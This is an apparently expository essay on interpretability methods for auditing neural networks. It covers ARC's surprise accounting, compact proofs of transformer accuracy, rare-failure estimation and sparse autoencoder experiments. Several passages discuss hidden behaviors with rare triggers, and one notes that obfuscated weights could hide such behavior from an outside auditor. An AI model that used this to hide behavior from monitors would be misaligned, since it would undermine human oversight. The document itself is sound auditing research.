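The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that carry the original inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, both wires have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start with opposite values. If the AND and OR gates were random, this opposition would weaken by half at each layer, from a correlation of −1 to −0.125 at the final gate. That slight tendency to disagree raises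 the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Noticing the pattern costs 15 bits on top of the earlier 1, so the total is

$$16 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.78125} \approx 107.17$$

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so flipping the inputs and swapping the gates flips the result. The bottom half therefore always gives the opposite of the top half. Since one of them must be TRUE, the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

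| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because it is a proof. There is also good reason to think no explanation has a lower total surprise. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR gate. About one in 8.4 million ($2^{23}$) random circuits of this shape would have the same pattern by accident. ARC's general rule is to compare an explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behavior. If the two match, a better explanation probably doesn't exist.

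The shortest explanation of this circuit is therefore also the true one, but a step-by-step search could easily miss it. Describing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Someone who judged the pattern by that improvement might discard it and never reach the true explanation, which needs only seven more bits.

### What the number of bits depends on

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but minimum description length is used to choose a hypothesis that fits some data. The shortest hypothesis for the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which doesn't mention any gates. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the goal is to explain why it behaves as it does.

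The difference matters when an auditor cannot try every input. If the auditor has tried 54 inputs and seen TRUE each time, "always TRUE" is only a guess about the other 202. Under surprise accounting, the explanation that covers all the gates already has the lowest total, at 23 bits compared with 23.4 for the one that mentions only the final OR gate. The full explanation also proves that the remaining outputs are TRUE.

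The number of bits depends on which circuits one considers possible. Counting 1 bit for the final OR gate assumes that the gate was equally likely to be an AND. If it could have been any of four kinds, each of the eight facts about gates would take 2 bits, and the total would be 31. A stricter count would also include the bits needed to specify which of the 15 gates each fact describes. ARC calls the set of possible circuits a reference class. Its researchers acknowledge that their choice is somewhat arbitrary and that they have not resolved how to choose one in general. Surprise accounting therefore depends on the choice of code, as description length does.

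### From circuits to trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, applies surprise accounting to networks that researchers trained rather than built by hand. It is a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and takes a list of two numbers, so it only has to identify which is smaller. It makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists.

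The network decides by comparing two scores, whose difference is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$. Here $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs, and the coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ change between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients need to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this that the network should fail about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the rate ARC measured.

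The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four regions takes 4, and the two near-equalities take about 22. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection to produce the network. This argument is weaker than the one for the Boolean circuit, where ARC knew exactly how the pattern had come about.

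ARC believes it more or less understands the next network, which has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers, but it has not managed to understand one with 16 neurons and 432 parameters that handles lists of ten. In the larger network, ARC found some neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to design a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the trained network's other neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to the design or calculate the network's accuracy from what it had found. A person can therefore understand an explanation well enough to build a working network from it while much of the original network remains unexplained.

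Checking each region separately, as ARC did for the smallest network, doesn't solve this. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation, so the explanation would soon take more bits than the network's own weights.

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

A proof is a stricter test of whether researchers understand a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), each with one layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences.

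The networks use attention, which determines how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. The attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. The networks then copy whatever they attend to, which is usually the largest number.

Gross and colleagues used this understanding to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Each proof contains a calculation that computes the bound from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound can never exceed the true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, so length here means the work of checking an explanation rather than the bits needed to send it. They also counted unexplained dimensions, the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the network's behavior fully if the proof's assumptions about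 its structure were correct.

They tried 102 proof strategies. Four of them illustrate the main results:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without one step | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but explains nothing, and it quickly becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 podcast interview, Gross told Filan that the proof takes about a minute for sequences of four numbers, but that for twenty numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

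The cubic proof relies only on the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to one number. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For example, to certify the sequence 12, 31, 50, 7, it checks simpler ones such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 31, 31, 50, 7. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type is right on all the relevant simpler sequences, it is also right on the original sequence. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs per position.

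The sub-cubic proof considers two numbers at a time and assumes the worst about the rest, so it doesn't have to go through all these combinations of three. The result is useful only because the researchers also know how attention depends on the size of the numbers and which parts of the network barely matter.

Shorter proofs therefore require more understanding of the network. Each shortcut ignores some differences between inputs, which is safe only if researchers know that the network treats those inputs alike. Without that knowledge, many of the shortest proofs certify an accuracy close to zero.

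But shorter proofs also certify less. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and certifies an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs only 16 times fewer operations than the cubic one, but the accuracy it certifies is 25 points lower. The networks' real accuracy is the same in all three cases, so the drop comes entirely from what the proofs fail to establish. An auditor who chose the shortest of the three could not rule out failure on almost 30% of sequences.

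Proofs of equal length can also differ greatly in what they certify. Gross and colleagues needed to know how low a sum such as $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ could go while considering only two variables at a time. The obvious method is to find the lowest value of each part and add them. That can give a much too pessimistic answer, because the two parts may reach their lowest values at different values of $y$. The researchers instead moved the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first part:

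$$\min_{x,y,z}\,(f+g) \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\big(f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\big) + \min_{y,z}\big(g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\big)$$

Here $\bar g(y)$ is the average of $g(y,z)$ over $z$. Suppose that when $y$ is 1, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. When $y$ is 2, $f$ is 10 and $g$ is between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. The sum of $f$ and $g$ is then never lower than 9. Adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of −1, while the improved method gives 9. The improved method works well when $g$ depends mostly on $y$, and Gross and colleagues knew from studying the networks that some parts behave this way.

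Leaving out this step cuts the certified accuracy from 0.702 to 0.349 but does not change the number of operations or unexplained dimensions, to the nearest power of two. In another pair of proofs of about the same length, a better way of limiting the errors raised the certified accuracy from about 0.000003 to 0.633. The researchers could not have told from length alone which of these proofs made better use of the network's structure.

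Some evidence suggests that the certified accuracy reflects faithfulness. Several short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, a simplification that fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same type certified higher accuracy for networks that fit the simplification better. For the type with the clearest trend, this fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the results.

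### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In these networks, the product of four tables of weights determines how much attention each number receives. One pattern in that product, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times stronger than the next, and the rest looks close to random. Gross told Filan that removing this noise probably makes the network slightly better, but a proof still has to show that the noise does no harm.

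Random errors usually cancel one another, but a worst-case proof has to allow for them all adding up. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but they would add up to 1 if all the signs agreed. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four tables separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof certified nothing useful.

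In a one-layer network, researchers can avoid this by multiplying the tables together and inspecting the result. Larger networks have nonlinear steps between their tables, so there is no single product to inspect. Gross told Filan that considering every way these steps might interact takes about as much work as running the network on every input.

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but doubts that they can scale to large networks. A proof has to account for every way a network's parts might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior in question. ARC also points out that proving that something has no pattern is often very hard. For example, about a tenth of the digits of π appear to be 0, and treating the digits as random predicts this, but nobody has proved it.

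ARC therefore works on what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume no structure except what someone has pointed out and are revised when someone points out more. ARC produced one for the network that finds the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy.

Gross was more optimistic about proofs in 2025. He told Filan that he had not found a fundamental obstacle to scaling them and was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise. Another of his projects tried to build proofs from crosscoders, which are SAEs that read several layers at once. It planned to treat the crosscoder's features as a complete explanation, then measure how much pairs of features affect each other in ways the explanation doesn't predict. Gross expected the resulting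 bounds on performance to be useless at first, but hoped the largest unexplained interactions would show researchers where their explanation was incomplete. Knowing where the gaps are could help an auditor even without a finished proof.

Assuming a lack of structure is risky in an audit. A hidden behavior is structure that nobody has pointed out yet, so a heuristic explanation could miss it and still predict the network's ordinary behavior well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which describes ARC's 2026 research program, proposes to address this by recording structure as training adds it to the network. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code would reveal no more than running it. If someone did this to a network's weights, an auditor who had only the finished network might have no practical way to find the hidden behavior.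 The proposal therefore helps the developer much more than an outside auditor who arrives after training.

### Conflicting accounts and unreliable stand-ins

Proofs can also help when researchers disagree about how a network works. Several teams have studied networks that learn group arithmetic, such as finding the single card shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Two published accounts of how networks do this conflicted, although each seemed to fit. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross tested both with compact proofs. Neither account was enough by itself to certify a useful level of accuracy, but a fuller account that the team developed was enough for many of the team's networks.

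Gross told Filan that the proof has two parts. The first shows that an idealized version of the network always gives the right answer because of a symmetry in the task. The second bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal. Much of the work in the second part was tedious, but Gross said that the methods carried over from the networks that find the largest number. An elegant, correct account of the ideal network could still describe the real one badly, so auditors need the second part to connect the explanation to the network they are auditing.

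A close match on familiar inputs is weaker evidence. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues tested simplified versions of networks, which researchers study in place of the originals. They used small transformers trained on tasks such as closing brackets in the right order. The simplified versions could match the originals closely on familiar kinds of input but differ from them on new ones. An auditor who studied only the simplified version could then draw the wrong conclusion about the inputs that earlier tests had not covered.

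The networks that find the largest number show how this might happen. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" describes them well, but Gross and colleagues found that the copying pattern in the weights is reliable only for numbers above about 6. This hardly affects a test on random sequences, because all four numbers are that small only about once in 7,000 times. But someone who used one of these networks only for numbers from 0 to 6 would always rely on the copying pattern where it is less reliable.

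### Estimating rare failures

These proofs certify average accuracy over all sequences, so even 0.953 leaves plenty of room for a rare and dangerous failure. Gross told Filan that researchers can easily give dangerous cases more weight, because the proofs already divide the inputs into cases. But the proofs might then certify much less.

ARC's researchers suggested a different approach when they introduced surprise accounting. They would first find the explanation with the lowest total surprise for the model's average performance, then keep adjusting it with an objective that concentrates on the rare, extreme part of the distribution where the bad event would occur. Including a hidden rule that fires once in 100,000 inputs might then reduce surprise by more bits than describing the rule adds.

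This is still far from practical use. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the organization now focuses less on total surprise than on whether its methods can estimate a network's behavior as accurately as random sampling with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of why such methods might help with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

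This approach gives up much of what people usually want from a short explanation. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as big as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to calculate how often the model causes a catastrophe, so the explanation might be very useful for detecting danger even if it scored badly on human interpretability.

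The clearest progress so far is on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple, untrained layered networks. Their method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, instead of running sampled inputs through the network. It tracks the activations' averages, how they vary together, and some finer statistics. At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

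The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers used it to estimate how often a value in the network would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. For events much rarer than one in 5,700, sampling is worse than guessing that they never happen. The new method had a typical error of less than 30% for events that occur roughly once in 570,000 samples.

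Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks, and training adds the kind of structure that their method assumes is absent. An ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, explains that the team moved to these simpler networks after methods that use a network's internals had already outperformed naive sampling in earlier work. ARC has started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks.

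ARC has not yet matched random sampling on even the 432-parameter trained model, and says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. In its 2026 account of its research program, ARC also says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of how to describe a network's structure and use it to improve an estimate.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director bets that finding an explanation for a network's behavior need not be much harder than training the network, but puts the chance of this below 50%. The director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete, and sees a significant chance that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

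## Experiments on sparse autoencoders

ARC cannot yet fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters, so nobody can check an explanation of a language model in the same way. SAEs allow a less direct test. Researchers can vary how many features an SAE uses, which makes the explanation shorter or longer, and measure what else changes.

### The curve of fidelity against sparsity

The standard training loss for an SAE has two terms:

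$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|\Big]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second is a penalty for each active feature, equal to its strength $z_i$ multiplied by $\lambda$. Suppose a feature with a strength of 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, using the feature adds a penalty of only 0.2, so the total loss falls. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the penalty is 0.6 and the loss is lower without the feature.

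This penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly, so several newer designs control it more directly. A TopK SAE keeps at most the $k$ highest-scoring features for each token. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

To compare designs, researchers train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$ and plot fidelity against L0. More active features normally give better fidelity. For example, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that raising $k$ from 32 to 128 in SAEs for GPT-2 reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. A new design counts as an improvement if its curve is higher than the old one's, meaning it rebuilds activations better from the same number of active features. Auditors should care about this curve only if SAEs that do well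 on it are also better in other ways.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and checked whether the SAEs' features pointed in the same directions as the true ones.

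When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, the TopK SAE, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs had an FVE of about 0.71, but the TopK SAE found only 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were common, so an auditor looking for a rare behavior could easily be looking for a feature that the SAE never learned.

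The researchers also tried a benchmark in which the true features are correlated, as they probably are in real networks. A TopK SAE with 20 active features and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 had almost the same FVE, 0.897 and 0.891, but their scores for recovering the true features were 0.644 and 0.489.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not learn properly. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the features' directions. One version had a frozen decoder, with random directions that never changed. Another had a frozen encoder, so that chance determined what each feature responded to. In a soft-frozen version, the stored directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above.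 (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one feature most related to a concept. For the editing score, the researchers changed features to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checked whether related facts, such as the language people speak there, stayed the same.

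| SAE | FVE | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs. But their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test. The trained SAE beats that by 0.221 and the soft-frozen one by 0.159, a considerable difference. When the classifier could use five features, the trained SAE reached 0.849 and the best baseline 0.797.

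The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a quite different direction that training favors, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 entries, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can still change the stored directions substantially. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to the favored direction from 0.6 to about 0.31. Under that limit, the FVE fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681.

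Training does improve SAEs. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs had a significantly higher FVE than a baseline in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. But a probing score of 0.7 is weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts if random directions score 0.69. Random directions may score this high partly because the dictionary is so large. Among 73,728 features, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

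### One SAE, several rankings

SAEBench, the test suite from Karvonen and colleagues, scores SAEs on practical tasks as well as fidelity. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used it in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* to study how training data affects an SAE. Two of their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had the same design, dictionary size and amount of training data, 25 million tokens. One learned from a random sample of activations, and the other from a deliberately varied sample, which the researchers built by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already picked.

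| Score | Random sample | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|
| Active features (L0) | 1,353 | 1,265 |
| Share of loss recovered | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Interpretability | 0.704 | 0.718 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.787 | 0.802 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.261 | 0.223 |
| Editing one fact | 0.653 | 0.634 |

The second SAE is sparser, easier to interpret, and better at picking out a concept with one feature. The first is more faithful to the model's output and better for changing its behavior. These differences are small, but the conflict between fidelity and interpretability was common. Across all models and designs, varied samples gave the higher interpretability score in 79% of comparisons, while random samples preserved fidelity better. A varied sample contains too many unusually large activations, which may make the features more distinctive but worse at representing typical text.

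Huang and colleagues found a conflict between fidelity and reliability. They checked whether a feature that is active on a text stays active when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. Common features nearly always did. Rare features, which were active on 0.5–5% of activations, did so less often when the SAE could use more features at once. They stayed active 64.5% of the time with 32 active features, 59.1% with 64, and 49.7% with 128. Dictionary size made little difference.

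The cause seems to be the cut-off in a TopK SAE. As $k$ grows, the scores of features just above and just below the cut-off get closer together, so a slight change in the activation can swap them. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last place kept, and fell to 155th after rewording. Features nearest the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

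This favors short explanations, since an auditor can rely more on each item in a list of 32 features than in a list of 128. But the test covers only features that were active on the original text. A short list may look reliable partly because it leaves out weak signals, which an auditor might want to see. The test also excludes features active on less than 0.5% of activations, which probably include many that matter for rare misbehavior.

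Huang and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that keeps a text's active features above their closest competitors when the text is reworded. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5%, while reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. Two SAEs with almost the same fidelity can therefore differ by nearly nine percentage points in this survival rate. The same change did not help in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model.

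### Predicting the effect of several features

An ordinary SAE's own arithmetic meets Ayonrinde and colleagues' condition of independent additivity, but later layers can make one feature's effect depend on another. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this dependence. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 strongest features and recorded how the model's response changed. They then fitted a formula that adds up one fixed effect per feature. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that this formula misses, so a residual of 0.05 means that separate effects account for 95% of the variation.

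SAE features did fairly well. In all 18 combinations of model and behavior, they had a lower typical residual than random rotations, which describe the same part of the activation using different directions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.022 for SAE features and 0.120 for the rotations. This test therefore separates learned features from random directions more consistently than the one-feature probing test, although the two tests generate their random directions differently.

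Better reconstruction did not make the combined effects easier to predict. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and measured how often the formula mispredicted whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the response. The table shows how strongly these mistakes correlated with each SAE's reconstruction error on the prompt and with its additivity residual.

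| Behavior | Correlation with reconstruction error | Correlation with additivity residual |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | −0.080 | 0.269 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.430 |
| Choosing the right name | −0.013 | 0.396 |

If poor reconstruction caused the mistakes, the first column would contain clearly positive numbers. They are all slightly negative.

The comparison is biased toward the additivity residual. The residual and the mistakes come from the same fitted formula and test cases, so some correlation between them is built in. The experiment also never removed the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error had little chance to cause mistakes. The result does show that an auditor can't use an SAE's FVE to judge whether its features' effects can be added together.

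Adding up separate effects worked much less well for steering, in which researchers add features to an activation to push the model toward some behavior. Ma and colleagues tested combinations of 16 published steering features on a set of difficult exam questions. The formula that added up the features' separate effects left 64% of the variation in the overall response unexplained. A longer formula that also included an effect for every pair of features was more accurate, leaving 39% unexplained, but it had 137 fitted values instead of 17.

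### Whether the same features come back

If an SAE's features belong to the model, a second SAE for the same model should recover them. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and comparing each with one trained on 500 million. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as recovered if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both similarities were above 0.7.

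| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK SAE | Recovered, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The ReLU SAE is the older design with a penalty on feature strengths.

Fidelity approached its final value much sooner. One ReLU SAE recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million tokens, compared with 99.5% after 500 million. An auditor who looked only at fidelity would think the two SAEs gave equally good explanations, even though most of their features differed. Some of the weaker matches were badly wrong. One paired a feature for medical topics such as cancer with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

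These SAEs were trained on different amounts of data, so the low numbers partly reflect incomplete training. But Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and still got substantially different features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data will make two SAEs agree if several conditions hold, one of which is that only one set of features minimizes the training loss. If several sets are equally good, two SAEs can still learn different ones, however much data they are trained on.

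The disagreement between SAEs may be less serious than it sounds. Ghosh and colleagues mention later research in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and fell into groups that covered the same part of the activation each time. Different SAEs might therefore pick out the same region but divide it into different features. This would still be a problem for an auditor who reports that "feature 2,782" shows deception, because another team's SAE may not have that feature. It would be safer to report a finding only if it can be replicated in a second SAE.

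### SAE features against plain probes

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a probe directly on the activations. SAE features are useful for detection only if they add something to this method, which takes less compute. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on activations from Gemma-2-9B and another on the SAE features computed from the same activations. They also tested conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts might help most: scarce data, wrong labels and very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. The SAE classifier did not outperform the activation classifier in any of these settings.

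Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues describe this experiment in *Position*, their defense of SAEs as a tool for finding unknown concepts. (The *Position* paper on whether SAEs learn the same features each time is a different paper.) Peng and colleagues also describe a study by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which four simpler methods detected 500 concepts in artificial texts better than an SAE did. These methods included a plain probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also compared SAE features with plain probes, including for detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data. It reported negative results in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

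Peng and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because SAEs usually lose some of the information in an activation. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain any information about the text that the activation lacks. Suppose a signal for harmful intent makes up 0.1% of the variance in a model's activations. Discarding that signal completely lowers the SAE's FVE by only 0.001. A probe on the original activation could still detect harmful intent almost perfectly, but a probe on the reconstruction couldn't detect it.

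*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) analyzes this loss mathematically. The paper first proves that reconstruction error and sparsity don't determine which probes still work. It constructs two reconstructions of the same data with the same total error and number of active features. One has its error in one direction and the other has it in a different direction, so each damages a probe that the other leaves intact.

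The paper then compares what it costs to leave out a whole direction. Suppose the activations in a sample vary along some direction with a total squared size of $\sigma^2$. Leaving it out adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared reconstruction error. The damage to a probe that depends on this direction is

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + c}\right)^2$$

where $c$ depends on how strongly the probe's training penalizes large weights. If $c$ is 1, a direction of size 100 has a cost of 0.98 and a direction of size 10 has a cost of 0.83. The smaller direction is almost as important to a probe, but the reconstruction error treats it as a tenth as important.

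Deshpande used this idea to train SAEs to also preserve the predictions of probes. In three pairs of GPT-2 runs, trained with 32 active features, the new SAEs distorted those predictions 10.6–11.4% less than ordinary SAEs and had slightly lower reconstruction error. The new SAE was clearly better on about two thirds of randomly chosen prediction targets, but clearly worse on almost a tenth. When Deshpande put the new SAEs' reconstructions back into GPT-2, the model was 0.9–2.4 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right name in a sentence than with ordinary SAEs. In a different model, probes limited to five features did slightly worse with the new method.

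In a test with artificial data, Deshpande specified which group of predictions the SAE should protect, and their distortion was 25% lower than with an ordinary SAE. This could help an auditor preserve signals of harmful intent. But the auditor would have to specify those signals before training the SAE, and could then use a plain probe instead.

### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs have done badly at detecting concepts that researchers chose in advance. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts. Unlike a probe, an SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, which the researcher can sort by how well they predict some outcome.

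In one example, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted clicks and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, such as asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another example, which is closer to auditing, researchers used SAEs to find which features of a chatbot's replies predicted people's preferences in the kind of data developers use for training. They found that people often preferred toxic replies.

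A feature doesn't have to be very reliable for this purpose. Once researchers have used it to form the hypothesis that toxic replies win, they can label the replies for toxicity directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This check addresses several of the problems with SAEs. For example, it will probably expose a feature that is an accident of one training run.

But the check can't reveal a concept that the SAE missed. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, most SAEs missed more than 90% of the features when some were much rarer than others. Peng and colleagues' examples concern patterns that occur often enough to predict clicks or preferences across a large dataset. A hidden behavior with a rare trigger may leave no such pattern. Peng and colleagues list auditing mainly as a promising future use. They also note that SAEs have recently had some success with known concepts,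 so the division between discovery and detection isn't absolute.

Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether SAEs with random parts are worse at discovery than fully trained SAEs. That experiment would be useful, because if a random SAE led to equally good hypotheses, that would be evidence that the discoveries depend mostly on the later selection and checking.

### Certifying an SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a formal test of whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's behavior. They replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. They allow only features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. This altered model acts as a stand-in for the original, and the test uses it to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average prediction error:

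$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average error on new text, and $R(h)$ is the stand-in's. The reconstruction gap $\epsilon$ is the average difference in error between the original model and a version that uses the SAE without restricting its features. The last term covers texts that need a feature missing from the earlier sample, where $\eta$ is how often such texts occur and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in error. The full test adds a margin because the number of texts is limited, and this margin shrinks as the number grows.

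Calculating the limit on the original model's error through the SAE tests the SAE, because a bad reconstruction makes the limit useless. Measuring the model's error directly would give a much tighter limit, but it wouldn't test the SAE. An SAE passes if the limit is lower than the error from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The table shows, for several layers, the lowest limit possible with unlimited data and the number of texts needed to pass a stricter version of the test. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction stayed the same with the SAE in place.

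| Layer | Lowest possible limit (bits) | Texts needed to pass | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.29 | Cannot pass | 0.8% |
| 16 | 17.05 | Cannot pass | 18.1% |
| 20 | 12.52 | 450,000 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 10.72 | 150,000 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 7.17 | 10,000 | 67.0% |

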